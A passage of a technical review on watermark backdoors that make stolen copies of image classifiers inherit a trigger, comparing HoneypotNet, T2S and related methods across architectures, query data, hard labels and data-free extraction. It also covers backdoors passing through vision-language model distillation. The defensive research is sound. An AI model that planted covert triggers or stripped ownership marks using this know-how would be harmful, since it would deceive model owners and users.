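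The update does not directly reward the protected model's own response to the trigger. That response comes from pre-training, but does not depend on it entirely. When Mei and colleagues started both models without a watermark, the protected model's final trigger success was only slightly lower. When they skipped pre-training altogether and started both models from random weights, the protected model reached only 36.47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 23.00% trigger success after 30 epochs. Presumably the shadow model's error is a poor guide while neither model can yet classify images.

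Pre-training also reduces computation, since the most demanding gradient is needed only in the last few epochs. Calculating it requires keeping the intermediate results of the shadow model's training step in memory and differentiating through them. On one RTX 3090 graphics card, an epoch on CIFAR-10 took 425 seconds and 4.9 GB of memory at a batch size of 100, so three epochs take about 21 minutes. A batch size of 1,000 cut the time to 137 seconds but raised the memory to 17.6 GB and reduced the number of updates per epoch from 500 to 50. These figures are for a ResNet-18, a small network by current standards. Mei and colleagues recommend the method mainly for models that run on small devices and suggest spreading the work over several graphics cards for larger models. Liu and colleagues avoided some of the computation by treating the student's weights before and after the step as equal,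 which is reasonable when the step is small.

The two methods rehearse quite different extractions:

| | HoneypotNet | T2S |
|---|---|---|
| What the owner trains | The new last layer | The whole protected model |
| Trigger | One patch, updated every round | 500 fixed images |
| Shadow model | Smaller than the protected model | Same architecture as the protected model |
| Query images in the rehearsal | 5,000 unrelated web pictures | The owner's training images |
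| Answers in the rehearsal | Soft labels | Soft labels |
| Path from shadow model to protected model | Through the trigger | Through the gradient |
| Length | 30 rounds of 15 epochs | 3 epochs after pre-training |

### A linear illustration

An invented example with two small models shows when the T2S gradient can work. Each input is a pair of numbers. Each model has two weights and outputs the first weight times the first number plus the second weight times the second number. The protected model has weights (1, 0), and the shadow model starts at (0, 0). The only clean query is (1, 0.2), the trigger is (0, 1), and the owner wants the output 1 on the trigger. Error is half the squared difference, and the shadow model's step size is 0.5.

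The protected model answers the query with 1 and the shadow model with 0. One step of distillation moves the shadow model's weights in the direction of the query:

$$(0,0)+0.5\times(1-0)\times(1,0.2)=(0.5,0.1).$$

The shadow model now outputs 0.1 on the trigger, which is 0.9 below the target of 1 but already higher than the protected model's output of 0.

To find out how the protected model should change, write *q* for the query, *t* for the trigger, *a* for the wanted output and η for the step size. The shadow model's new weights are *s*′ = *s* + η(*w*·*q* − *s*·*q*)*q*, where the dot stands for the sum of products that gives a model's output. The chain rule yields

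$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}=-\eta\,(a-s'\!\cdot t)\,(q\cdot t)\,q=-0.5\times0.9\times0.2\times(1,0.2)=(-0.09,-0.018).$$

The owner moves against the gradient, which raises both weights. A step of size 1 gives (1.09, 0.018). The protected model then answers the query with about 1.094 instead of 1, and a shadow model trained on that answer outputs 0.109 on the trigger instead of 0.1. That output improved only because the answer to the clean query changed. For the shadow model to output 1 on the trigger after a single distillation step, the protected model would have to answer the query with 10.

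The factor *q*·*t* measures how much the query and the trigger overlap. If the query is (1, 0), it is orthogonal to the trigger and the factor is 0. The shadow model moves to (0.5, 0) and outputs 0 on the trigger. Its error is larger than before, but the gradient is zero, so the owner learns nothing about how to improve the protected model.

If the protected model must keep answering the earlier query (1, 0.2) with exactly 1, the owner can change the weights only in directions orthogonal to the query. The gradient points along the query, so this constraint removes all of it. The owner can still plant an ordinary backdoor in the protected model. The weights (0.8, 1), for example, give 0.8 + 0.2 = 1 on the query and the wanted output of 1 on the trigger. But the extractor receives the same answer as before, so the shadow model again ends up at (0.5, 0.1), with a trigger output of 0.1.

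Longer training does not remove the obstacle. Phuong and Lampert (2019), in *Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation*, proved that a linear classifier that starts from zero weights and learns from soft labels acquires only the part of the teacher's weights that lies in directions the queries cover. In the example, training to convergence on the one query would give weights of about (0.96, 0.19) and a trigger output of 0.19, with or without the planted backdoor. *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026) extends the result to other starting weights. The student closes its gap to the teacher only in the directions the queries cover and keeps its starting weights in all other directions.

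Phuong and Lampert also proved that the student fully recovers the teacher's weights once it has at least as many queries as each input has numbers. A copy of the model with weights (0.8, 1) would then inherit the full trigger. But a second query, (1, 0), exposes the change, because the model with the backdoor answers 0.8 and the original answered 1. In a linear model with one output, a trigger can therefore pass to the copy only if the owner alters some clean answers.

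Neural networks obey a similar rule for small steps, but the overlap has a different form. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studies students that learn to recognise digits by matching a teacher's unrelated extra outputs on random noise. To a first approximation, a training step on one input changes the answer to another only through a kernel, which compares how the two outputs respond to changes in the weights. The kernel is *q*·*t* in a linear model with one output, but in a network it depends on the current weights, so two inputs that look unrelated can still affect each other. Transfer stops when the two responses are nearly orthogonal, as in the example.

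A very small overlap can be enough if it persists. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) repeated this kind of digit experiment and measured, at each step, the overlap between the direction in which training pushed the student and the direction that would have improved its digit recognition. The average overlap was 0.0075, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means orthogonal ones. After about 300 steps, the students classified 55.28% of digits correctly. When Kitkana and Arora removed the overlapping part of each step, accuracy fell to 10.14%, which is chance level, although the students matched the extra outputs just as well. An extractor takes far more than 300 steps, so T2S may not need much overlap per query either. However, the teachers and students in this experiment started from the same weights, which helps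 this kind of transfer, and an extractor training a new network would not start from the teacher's initial weights.

### Room in the wrong-class probabilities

The example with one output overstates the owner's difficulty, because a classifier has an output for every class. The owner mainly needs to preserve the predicted class, so the other outputs are partly free to change.

Suppose the two small models now have a separate pair of weights for each of two classes and predict the class with the higher score. The protected model has weights (1, 0) for class 1 and (0, 2) for class 2. The extractor sends two queries, (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2). The shadow model again starts from zero and takes one step of size 0.5 on both queries together. Its weights become (1, 0) for class 1 and (0, 0.08) for class 2. In the table, the class 1 score is before the slash and the class 2 score is after it.

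| Input | Protected model | Shadow model after one step |
|---|---|---|
| Query (1, 0.2) | 1 / 0.4 | 1 / 0.016 |
| Query (1, −0.2) | 1 / −0.4 | 1 / −0.016 |
| Trigger (0, 1) | 0 / 2 | 0 / 0.08 |

The protected model predicts class 1 on both queries, with the same class 1 scores it would give without the backdoor. The shadow model still predicts class 2 on the trigger because it learned from the protected model's class 2 scores, which are higher for the query that leans towards the trigger and lower for the one that leans away. If the extractor had received only the predicted class, coded as 1 for class 1 and 0 for class 2, the shadow model's class 2 weights would have stayed at zero and both classes would have scored 0 on the trigger.

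The utility term in T2S depends only on the probability of the true class, so it does not constrain how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. If the protected model gives a cat photograph "cat 0.80, dog 0.15", the owner can move 0.03 from "dog" to "frog" without increasing that term. HoneypotNet is stricter, because the first part of its objective compares all the probabilities with the original ones. The same shift would increase that part, so the new layer will learn it only if the gain on the trigger is larger.

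*Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data* (Behrens and Zdeborová, 2025) showed how much information about unseen inputs these small probabilities can carry. Behrens and Zdeborová trained a GPT-2 model to memorise 6,000 random sequences of numbers, each with a class drawn at random from 1,000. A student of the same architecture learned from the soft labels for 80% of the sequences. It classified 65% of the remaining sequences correctly, although there was no rule to discover and guessing would have given 0.1%. In smaller networks, setting the lowest probabilities to zero reduced the effect, and so did deleting one class's probabilities from the labels of all other classes. The experiments used softened labels, in which the small probabilities are larger. With nearly hard labels, the information disappeared.

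An owner can also influence the copy without training the protected model at all, by changing the probabilities as the service returns them. Mazeika, Li and Forsyth (2022) do this in *How to Steer Your Adversary*. They calculate essentially the same number for each class as in the T2S gradient, then move probability from the classes that help least to the class that helps most, up to a fixed limit. This takes about three extra forward passes (runs of an input through the network) per query. In their test, the copy became abnormally confident in a chosen label for an image the extractor had never queried. But the defender had full access to the copy after every training step, whereas a real owner would have to use a shadow model instead. For a related defence that only tries to make copies less accurate, Mazeika and colleagues found that changes calculated on a shadow model did carry over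 to the extractor's network.

Wrong-class probabilities cannot be the only way a trigger reaches the copy, because many HoneypotNet and T2S triggers also survived extraction with hard labels. With hard labels, the owner still has some choice over how to label images near the border between two classes and images the protected model would get wrong anyway. The T2S model gets about 10% of CIFAR-10 test images wrong. The owner could still push a copy towards the trigger's answer by choosing which wrong class such images receive, though neither group of researchers tested whether this happens.

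## Does the trigger survive in copies with a different architecture or different query data?

An owner who simulates an extraction has to choose an architecture for the shadow model and images to query with. A real attacker will usually choose different ones. Either difference could change how much the queries overlap with the trigger, and so prevent the trigger from surviving in the copy.

### Different architectures

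HoneypotNet protects a ResNet34 by using a ResNet18 to simulate the attacker's copy. To test other architectures, Wang and colleagues trained copies with five architectures, using the same extraction method and 30,000 ImageNet queries each time. All five are convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, but VGG16 and DenseNet121 connect their layers differently from the ResNets. The table shows the trigger success rate, in whole percentages, on small photographs of 200 bird species (CUBS200) and everyday objects (Caltech256).

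| Copy's architecture | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CUBS200 | Caltech256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 (as the protected model) | 59 | 86 | 78 | 79 |
| ResNet18 (as the shadow model) | 59 | 70 | 78 | 66 |
| ResNet50 | 60 | 67 | 68 | 61 |
| VGG16 | 97 | 87 | 90 | 62 |
| DenseNet121 | 52 | 54 | 65 | 58 |

The trigger's success rate in copies ranged from 51.68% in DenseNet121 to 97.16% in VGG16, both on CIFAR-10. Correctly guessing the extractor's architecture did not visibly help the owner. Success was no higher in copies with the shadow model's architecture than in ResNet34 copies on any task, and it was 16 points lower on CIFAR-100 and 13 points lower on Caltech256. Matching the protected model's architecture may matter more than matching the shadow model's, but the results include no measure of variation between runs.

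Wang and colleagues attribute the differences to the trigger, because how well a universal adversarial perturbation transfers depends on the architecture. They consider VGG16 less robust than the others, which would explain its high rates on three of the four tasks. But if VGG16 is easy to fool in general, an independent VGG16 might also give the chosen answer to the patch, and part of the 97% would not be due to copying. Their control copies, made from an unprotected model, all used ResNet34, so they don't test this. Wang and colleagues also expect a more complex shadow model, or several different ones, to improve transfer, but this remains a conjecture.

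Mei and colleagues tested architectures that differ more. In T2S, the shadow model has the same architecture as the protected model, which was ResNet-18 in one test and MobileViT-s in another. MobileViT-s combines convolution with attention, the mechanism that transformers use to relate distant parts of an input. The extractor received soft labels and tried four architectures, including WRN-16-4, a wider relative of ResNet, and ViT-s, a small vision transformer. The table shows the copy's accuracy before the slash and the trigger success rate after it.

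| Copy's architecture | Protected ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Protected MobileViT-s, Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 86.9 / 99.9 | 53.5 / 96.6 |
| WRN-16-4 | 89.0 / 100.0 | 51.5 / 89.9 |
| MobileViT-s | 83.0 / 85.2 | 48.5 / 93.9 |
| ViT-s | 70.8 / 80.5 | 41.0 / 86.1 |

On CIFAR-10, the trigger almost always worked in the two convolutional copies, with a success rate of 99.87% in ResNet-18, compared with 80.53% in ViT-s. Mei and colleagues suggest that transformers often need larger and better training sets, and conclude that architecture does not directly affect their method. The copies' accuracies partly support this view, since ViT-s had the lowest accuracy and the lowest trigger success in both tests. On Tiny-ImageNet, the trigger worked best in a ResNet-18 copy, even though the owner had simulated a MobileViT-s. That copy was also the most accurate, and was more accurate than the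 protected model, which classified 50% of images correctly.

Lower accuracy does not fully explain the lower trigger success. On CIFAR-10, the MobileViT-s copy's accuracy was less than 4 points below the ResNet-18 copy's, but its trigger success was almost 15 points lower. Giving the transformers many more queries would show whether this gap in trigger success disappears once they learn the ordinary task equally well. Even 80% trigger success would give an owner strong evidence of copying, since independent ResNet-18 models gave the chosen answer to only 0.3% of the triggers.

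Mei and colleagues also distilled their ResNet-18 models into MobileNet-v2, a small network designed for phones. The trigger's success rate was 73.87% on CIFAR-10 and 80.67% on CIFAR-100. However, the MobileNet-v2 copies also learned from the true labels, so the result does not isolate the effect of architecture.

For conferrable examples, the CIFAR-10 experiment is a clean test of new architectures, because all 36 models used in the search were ResNet20 networks. Lukas and colleagues then trained DenseNet, VGG16 and VGG19 copies on the owner's training images, using the protected model's answers as labels. These copies were 90% to 91% accurate, slightly better than the protected model. Lukas and colleagues count a fingerprint as removed if a copy is at least 85.55% accurate but gives the expected answers less often than a set threshold, which was 75% at the limit on pixel changes they mainly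 used. By this standard, the fingerprint survived in all three architectures.

The second experiment, on small ImageNet photographs, included several architectures in the search, so it doesn't test unfamiliar ones. It does compare copies with independent models of the same architecture. The figures are the percentage of examples that received the expected wrong answer.

| Architecture | Copies | Independent models | Difference |
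|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 97 | 47 | 50 |
| ResNet56 | 99 | 50 | 49 |
| DenseNet | 90 | 47 | 43 |
| VGG19 | 76 | 34 | 42 |
| MobileNetV2 | 97 | 61 | 36 |

The difference between copies and independent models was smallest for MobileNetV2. Its copies had one of the highest success rates, but independent MobileNetV2 models made many of the same mistakes. VGG19 copies had the lowest success rate. An owner who checks a model through its public interface normally doesn't know its architecture, so one threshold has to work for all of them. Here it would have to lie between 61% and 76%, a much narrower range than the gap for any single architecture. In HoneypotNet, by contrast, VGG16 copies responded to the trigger most often on three tasks, so how easily a trigger carries over to an architecture seems to depend on the trigger as well.

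Wang and Zhao found another way a success rate can mislead. They rebuilt the shadow-model backdoor of Ge and colleagues in a ResNet-34 and distilled it into MobileNet-V2, ShuffleNet-V2 and DenseNet students. On 50 ImageNet classes, students that learned from both the teacher's soft labels and the true labels gave the attacker's chosen answer to 54% to 62% of triggered images, compared with about 1% for clean networks. The trigger raised the rate by only 13 to 18 points, because the students already gave that answer to roughly 40% of images without a trigger. They did so because they had learned from a badly damaged teacher that was only 27% accurate.

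Wang and Zhao's own trigger, which they made without a shadow model, raised the rate by 67 to 78 points in the same three architectures. A trigger can evidently transfer between convolutional networks without one, so survival in a new architecture is not by itself evidence that the shadow model helped.

### Different query images

In all of HoneypotNet's tests, the owner simulates extraction with images from CC3M, while the extractor queries with images from ImageNet. The ResNet18 copies come closest to isolating the effect of this change, because they share the shadow model's architecture. The trigger worked on 59% to 78% of images in these copies. Wang and colleagues report no extraction that used CC3M, so it is unclear how much the change of images contributed to the shortfall. The change may also be fairly mild, because both collections consist largely of everyday photographs from the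 web, and ImageNet's thousand classes include many of the animals and objects that the protected models recognise.

Mei and colleagues made the missing comparison. T2S simulates extraction with the owner's training images, and they tested it against extractors who used either those images or one of three other sets. The protected model and the copy were both ResNet-18, and the extractor received soft labels. Accuracy is again before the slash and trigger success after it.

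| Extractor's queries | Protected CIFAR-10 model | Protected CIFAR-100 model |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86.9 / 99.9 | 59.2 / 94.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 82.3 / 99.8 | 65.3 / 95.4 |
| STL-10 | 87.8 / 100.0 | 64.2 / 97.6 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 87.5 / 100.0 | 65.4 / 98.5 |

Querying with other images instead of the owner's training images raised the average success rate in four cases and lowered it slightly in two. For the CIFAR-10 model, the changes are too small to mean anything because nearly every trigger already worked. For the CIFAR-100 model, STL-10 and Tiny-ImageNet raised the rate by 2 to 3 points, only slightly more than the variation between runs. The results are stronger evidence that changing the images did little harm than that it helped.

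This test is harder when the data sets overlap less. STL-10 shares nine of its ten labelled classes with CIFAR-10, and Tiny-ImageNet contains several kinds of cat, dog and frog, which are also CIFAR-10 classes. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have no classes in common. When extractors used one to copy a model trained on the other, their copies were 5 to 6 points less accurate than copies made with the owner's images, but the trigger still worked 99.76% and 94.48% of the time.

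Mei and colleagues suggest a possible reason for the higher rates. The protected model is trained both to classify its training images correctly and to pass on the trigger, and the first goal may partly counteract the second. Images from outside the training set weren't subject to this conflict, so the model's answers to them may carry more of the trigger. This is consistent with the method's objective, in which the utility term applies only to the model's answers to training images.

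A simpler possibility is that classifiers tend to be less certain about images they were not trained on, which leaves more probability in the wrong classes to carry the trigger. If Mei and colleagues are right, the extra probability should go mainly to the chosen class. An owner could check whether it does.

Lukas and colleagues saw a similar tendency in conferrable examples. Their shadow models used the CIFAR-10 training images, and some of their extractors used CINIC, which extends CIFAR-10 with shrunken ImageNet photographs of the same ten classes. The CINIC copies gave the expected wrong answers more often than copies made with CIFAR-10, although they were 2.16 points less accurate. Independent models gave those answers less often when trained on CINIC than on CIFAR-10, so the gap between copies and independent models was wider with CINIC. Lukas and colleagues say that models trained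 on the same images tend to share weaknesses, which would explain the lower rate in the independent models but not the higher rate in the copies.

The same pattern appeared when the extractor started with a network already trained on ImageNet. Training this network further on the protected model's outputs for CIFAR-10 images removed the fingerprint, but training it on the outputs for CINIC images did not. Lukas and colleagues suspect that the protected model's mistakes didn't carry over with CIFAR-10 because the network adapted to that data too quickly, passing 80% accuracy after one run through it.

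They conclude that the fingerprint becomes harder to remove as the extractor's data become less like the owner's. CINIC is weak support for such a general claim, because it has the same classes as CIFAR-10 and includes the CIFAR-10 images. For text, *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) also reports strong transfer through data sets that the backdoor's publisher had not anticipated.

### Images too distant to copy from

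*ComMark* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) helps test whether more distant queries always preserve a trigger better, because it tested a CIFAR-10 classifier with queries as remote as traffic signs and faces. ComMark simulates changes to the input, such as cropping, blur and noise, but not extraction, so its results show how distant queries affect a trigger but not whether a shadow model would help.

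The trigger in ComMark is a form of image compression. The owner discards fine detail from the whole image, much as JPEG does, and trains the model to give compressed images the chosen answer. The table compares this trigger with a conventional one, text stamped on the image. It shows accuracy before the slash and trigger success after it. All copies are ResNet18 networks, like the protected model.

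| Extractor's queries | Compression trigger | Text stamp |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 78 / 98 | 36 / 9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 72 / 99 | 53 / 21 |
| Traffic signs | 23 / 69 | 18 / 56 |
| Faces | 28 / 71 | 16 / 75 |

When the queries were images of traffic signs or faces, the compression trigger's success rate fell to about 70%. But those copies classified only 23% and 28% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, where guessing would give 10%, so an extractor would have little use for them. An extractor who wants a working copy therefore can't use queries that differ too much from the images the model is meant to classify.

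The remaining 70% is also hard to interpret. The text stamp failed in the better copies but appeared to work in the worst ones, the opposite of what we would expect if the copies had inherited the trigger. As with the poor data-free copies of CIFAR-10 models, the worst copies may be giving most images the same class. The clearest example used random noise as the trigger, CIFAR-100 images as queries and VGG16 as the copy. The copy's accuracy was 10%, no better than guessing, but it gave the chosen answer to 95% of triggered images. Measuring the trigger's own contribution, as Wang and Zhao did, would reveal such cases.

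ComMark's architecture tests have the same weakness. When the extractor used CIFAR-10 images, ResNet34 copies reached 76% accuracy and 93% trigger success, which is good evidence of survival. VGG16 copies reached 28% and 77%, and copies with AlexNet, an older convolutional network, reached 32% and 82%. Lukas and colleagues made VGG16 copies with 91% accuracy on the same task, so the low accuracy here must come from a poor extraction rather than a limit of VGG16. Yang and colleagues also changed architecture and images together. The most accurate copy in that test, a DenseNet161 trained on answers to Tiny-ImageNet images, classified only 39% of images correctly but gave the chosen answer to 99.6% of compressed ones.

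### Larger models

Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *As Student Rollouts Continue, Visual Backdoors Keep Growing*, studied vision-language models with 2 to 13 billion parameters, which take a picture and a written question and write an answer. The trigger was a subtle texture in the picture, meant to make the model refuse to answer. Fu and colleagues used no shadow model. They distilled each teacher by letting the student write its own answers and training it to match the teacher's probabilities for each next word.

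The experiments covered two teacher–student pairs in each of three model families, one with a student the same size as the teacher and one with a smaller student. None of the six students learned the backdoor when their training pictures did not contain the trigger, as in an ordinary extraction. The backdoor appeared only once triggered pictures made up a certain share of the training data, and it strengthened sharply beyond that point.

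When the student and teacher differed in size, the trigger had to appear in a larger share of the pictures to carry over. In the LLaVA-1.5 family, with the trigger in 10% of the pictures, a student of the teacher's size refused to answer 99% of triggered inputs, while a student about half that size refused none. At 12.5%, the smaller student also refused 99%. The other two families showed the same pattern, but size may not be the cause. Fu and colleagues built the teacher from the same published weights that a same-size student started from, whereas a smaller student had to start from different weights.

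Fu and colleagues also trained teachers in which the trigger made refusals more probable without changing the answer the teacher wrote. When the trigger was also a texture covering the whole picture, the backdoor partly transferred to students whose training pictures contained no trigger, though less than when some of the pictures did. They suspect that natural pictures share faint texture features with the trigger, but say that the mechanism remains unclear.

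In all six pairs, the teacher and student belong to the same model family, and Fu and colleagues leave transfer between families to future work. Transfer between families is more relevant to the owner of a commercial model, because an extractor will often start from another company's open model. The extractor may also never see the full word probabilities that this kind of distillation depends on.

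## Does the trigger survive extraction methods that were not simulated?

An extractor can use the architecture and images the owner expected but copy the model with a method the owner did not simulate. HoneypotNet and T2S both simulate a simple attacker who sends real images, records all the probabilities, and trains a network on them. A real extractor may choose queries more carefully, see only the top class, synthesise the queries, or combine the protected model's outputs with other training signals.

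### More efficient queries

Wang and colleagues tested HoneypotNet against five extraction methods, each limited to 30,000 queries.

KnockoffNets is closest to the simulated procedure. The extractor sends public images, such as a sample of ImageNet, to the protected model and trains a ready-made network on the probabilities it returns. According to *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019), this requires no knowledge of the protected model's training data, architecture or task.

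ActiveThief chooses its queries in rounds. After each round, the extractor runs the unfinished copy on the remaining images and uses the results to pick the next batch. Wang and colleagues ran two versions, one that picks the images the copy is least certain about and one that picks the images that differ most from those already sent. *A framework for the extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) used a similar approach and produced copies that agreed closely with the original, using only 10% to 30% of the available images.

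*Fully Exploiting Every Real Sample* (Zhao, Deng et al., 2024) presents SPSG, an extraction method that gets more information from each image. The extractor divides the image into patches of similar pixels, changes one patch at a time and records how the model's answer changes. It then trains the copy to match both the answers and these sensitivities. Changing patches instead of single pixels reduces the number of queries per image from about a million to about a hundred.

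The fifth method, *Black-Box Dissector* (2021), needs only hard labels. Copies trained on hard labels are usually poor because the labels omit the runner-up classes. In one example, a bird classifier assigned a photograph a probability of 0.136 for "Anna hummingbird" and 0.117 for "common yellowthroat", but the hard label includes only the hummingbird. The extractor therefore covers the part of the image that the copy bases its answer on and sends the image again, hoping the label will change to the runner-up. To limit overfitting, the copy is also trained on its own averaged predictions for randomly covered images.

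Across the five methods and four data sets, HoneypotNet's trigger succeeded on 56.99% to 92.35% of images. The table compares KnockoffNets with the hard-label method. Each entry shows the copy's accuracy before the slash and the trigger's success rate after it.

| Extraction method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CUBS200 | Caltech256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnockoffNets, soft labels | 82.3 / 59.4 | 50.6 / 85.7 | 60.0 / 78.3 | 69.0 / 79.1 |
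| Black-Box Dissector, hard labels | 75.0 / 78.6 | 38.8 / 80.1 | 30.5 / 92.4 | 48.0 / 79.0 |

The other three methods gave rates between 57% and 84%, so choosing queries more cleverly did not remove the trigger. Hard labels did not remove it either, although they produced much less accurate copies. When Wang and colleagues used the same hard-label method on an unprotected model, the copies gave the chosen answer to fewer than 1% of triggered images from other classes, so the results are not explained by the accidental bias that poor classifiers sometimes have towards the chosen class.

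However, *Black-Box Dissector* may have helped the owner, because it covers parts of its queries with rectangles of random pixels. HoneypotNet's trigger is also a small square pasted over the image, so the queries may have resembled triggered images more than ordinary photographs do. A test with plain hard labels would show whether this resemblance matters, but Wang and colleagues did not run one on HoneypotNet.

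The success of conferrable examples also depended fairly little on which ordinary extraction method was used. On small ImageNet photographs, Lukas and colleagues found that 97% of the examples worked on a copy made by the procedure they had simulated. The rate was 98% with KnockoffNets and 90% with a method that starts from a few images and adds versions of them shifted slightly towards the copy's decision boundaries.

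### Hard labels

Mei and colleagues compared soft and hard labels more directly. They ran KnockoffNets with 50,000 queries, using the protected model's own training images and architecture. With soft labels, this is nearly the extraction that T2S simulates, except that the copy starts from scratch. They repeated the attack with hard labels and also tried a data-free method. The table gives the average trigger success over five random trials, in the order soft labels / hard labels / data-free.

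| Trigger | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text stamp | 1 / 0 / 85 | 35 / 0 / 72 | 1 / 0 / 65 |
| Entangled with the task's features | 15 / 1 / 87 | 51 / 4 / 75 | 44 / 10 / 70 |
| SSW, starting from trained models | 65 / 22 / 100 | 91 / 15 / 100 | 85 / 87 / 94 |
| SSW, from scratch | 90 / 72 / 100 | 93 / 35 / 100 | 89 / 88 / 99 |
| T2S | 100 / 98 / 100 | 95 / 69 / 100 | 94 / 90 / 99 |

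Only the last three rows use a simulated extractor. On CIFAR-100, these three methods look equally good with soft labels, but with hard labels T2S fell from 95.42% to 68.68% and SSW trained from scratch fell from 92.73% to 34.75%. On Tiny-ImageNet, none of the three lost more than 4 points.

A T2S copy that responds to 69% of the triggers is still easy to recognise, because independent CIFAR-100 models responded to only 0.12% of them. The lower response rate matters more if the extractor then tries to remove what remains of the backdoor, or if the owner can make only a few test queries.

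*Neural Honeytrace* offers an explanation from information theory. It treats the protected model's answers as a channel that has to carry both the task and the trigger. If *X* is the label the model would give and *Y* is what the extractor receives after any marking, then

$$I(X;Y)\le H(X),$$

where *I* is the information that *Y* carries about *X* and *H* is the entropy, the average information in a label. With ten equally common classes, a hard label carries at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. Reporting the correct class already uses all of this, so there is no room to indicate how closely a query resembles the trigger. The argument concludes that errors are inevitable.

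But the owner can tolerate some errors, so the protected model can return an unexpected class for a small share of queries. The pattern of those answers can pass the trigger to the extracted copy without making the protected model useless. *Neural Honeytrace* does this by randomly changing the returned label, more often for queries that resemble the trigger. T2S also shows that the limit is not absolute, since 97.56% of triggers survived hard labels on CIFAR-10.

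Hard labels can strengthen a trigger. Suppose the bird classifier rates the hummingbird barely more likely than the yellowthroat, and its owner moves 0.02 of probability from the hummingbird to the yellowthroat. The soft label changes only slightly, but the hard label switches to the yellowthroat. If the model had been 95% sure of the hummingbird, the same shift would not have changed the hard label. So hard labels should erase the trigger's influence on queries where the model is confident and may magnify it on the rest.

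Some of the evidence fits this. MEA-Defender splices two ordinary images together as its trigger and does not simulate an extractor. In *Neural Honeytrace*'s tests on the bird data set, MEA-Defender's trigger success rose from 69.4% to 97.6% with hard labels. The extractor in those tests queried with ImageNet photographs, many of which show no bird. HoneypotNet's rate on birds also rose. On Tiny-ImageNet, Mei and colleagues' protected model classified only about half of the test images correctly, so it was probably unsure about many of the queries too.

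Other results do not fit this explanation. T2S lost only 2 points on CIFAR-10, where the model should have been most confident, and MEA-Defender fell from 61.8% to 40.8% on CIFAR-10 even though the queries came from a different data set. A direct test would sort the queries by the protected model's confidence and train a separate hard-label copy on each half.

An extractor who receives probabilities can also soften them, which gives the less likely classes more weight in training. The usual way is to raise each probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is called the temperature, and rescale the results to add up to 1. At *T* = 2, "cat 0.80, dog 0.15, frog 0.05" becomes about "cat 0.59, dog 0.26, frog 0.15". In DeepTracer, which does not simulate an extractor either, Yang and colleagues found that the copy's accuracy and trigger success both tended to rise with temperature. An extractor who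 softens the probabilities to get a better copy may therefore also preserve more of the trigger.

### Synthetic queries

In data-free extraction, a generator network creates the queries. Truong, Walls and colleagues trained the generator to produce images on which the copy's predictions still differ from the protected model's (*Data-Free Model Extraction*, 2020). With 20 million queries, their copy of a CIFAR-10 model reached 92% of the original's accuracy.

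Mei and colleagues used this method with the same number of queries, 400 times as many as in their other tests. T2S and both versions of SSW kept 100% success on the two CIFAR data sets. But the plain text stamp also kept 84.80% on CIFAR-10, though it kept only 1.20% when the extractor used real images and soft labels. Every trigger in the comparison kept at least 65% on every data set, so surviving this kind of extraction is little evidence that simulating an extractor helps.

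The copy was 89% accurate, so the text stamp's survival does not come from a bad copy, as some earlier data-free results may have. A more likely explanation is that the generator was in effect searching for the trigger, because it searches for images on which the two models disagree, and they disagree on triggered inputs as long as the copy lacks the trigger. The generator may therefore produce images that share enough features with the trigger to pass it on. Mei and colleagues did not check this by examining the generated images.

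The trigger in *Neural Honeytrace* also survived three data-free methods, with success rates of 50% to 71%. In all four cases where the same method was run with both hard and soft labels, hard labels gave a slightly higher rate. Presumably, a generator that keeps searching for disagreements can make up for some of the information missing from each hard label.

Triggers survive data-free extraction, but this is less useful to owners because the extraction takes many queries and sometimes fails. Zhao and colleagues tried five such methods on photographs of birds and indoor scenes. The methods needed 1.6 to 5.8 million queries, and training collapsed in 10% to 40% of runs. Wang and colleagues left data-free extraction out of their HoneypotNet tests because it takes so many queries.

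### Cleaned answers and other outputs

An extractor who suspects that the answers carry a hidden signal may try to filter it out, for example by sending several altered versions of each image and averaging the answers. The alterations should leave the object's class unchanged, but they may disrupt a signal that depends on fine detail.

*Neural Honeytrace* tested averaging answers against triggers made without a simulated extractor. On CIFAR-10, averaging cut MEA-Defender's success rate from 61.8% to 15.6% and the entangled trigger's from 39.9% to 2.1%. The copies lost at most 1.2 points of accuracy. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Mei and colleagues tested an extractor who averages answers. HoneypotNet and T2S might resist averaging better if their influence on the answers depends on broad features of the image, but they could also be vulnerable to it because both rely on small shifts in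 probability.

Embedding services return the features a network computes for an image, and an extractor can train a copy to reproduce those features instead of class probabilities. In *Steal the Knowledge, Inherit the Mark*, Karim, Feigl and colleagues (2026) studied this with marks that need no trigger. They placed one mark in the features of a CIFAR-100 model and another in its class scores, then trained copies on one output or the other. Over ten runs, every copy inherited the mark in the output it was trained on, while the other mark stayed at chance level.

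HoneypotNet's new last layer changes only the class probabilities, so a service that also returned the features from the layer before would give an extractor access to an unmarked model. T2S trains the whole network, so the features may carry some of the trigger, but its simulated extractor learns only from probabilities.

### True labels

Extractors may also have true labels for some of their images. As in ordinary distillation, they can combine these with the protected model's answers by minimising

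$$(1-\kappa)\,\ell\big(y,S(x)\big)+\kappa\,\ell\big(F(x),S(x)\big),$$

where *y* is the true label, *F* the protected model, *S* the copy, and κ the weight on the protected model's answer. When ℓ is the cross-entropy, this is equivalent to training on a blend of the two labels. Suppose the protected model answers "cat 0.80, dog 0.15, frog 0.05" for a cat, with the probability for "frog" serving to pass on the trigger. With equal weights, the blend is "cat 0.90, dog 0.075, frog 0.025". The true label has halved the signal.

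Mei and colleagues used this method to distill their models into MobileNet-v2 copies. The table gives the average trigger success and its standard deviation over five trials.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| SSW, starting from trained models | 60.36 ± 16.26 | 56.60 ± 21.77 |
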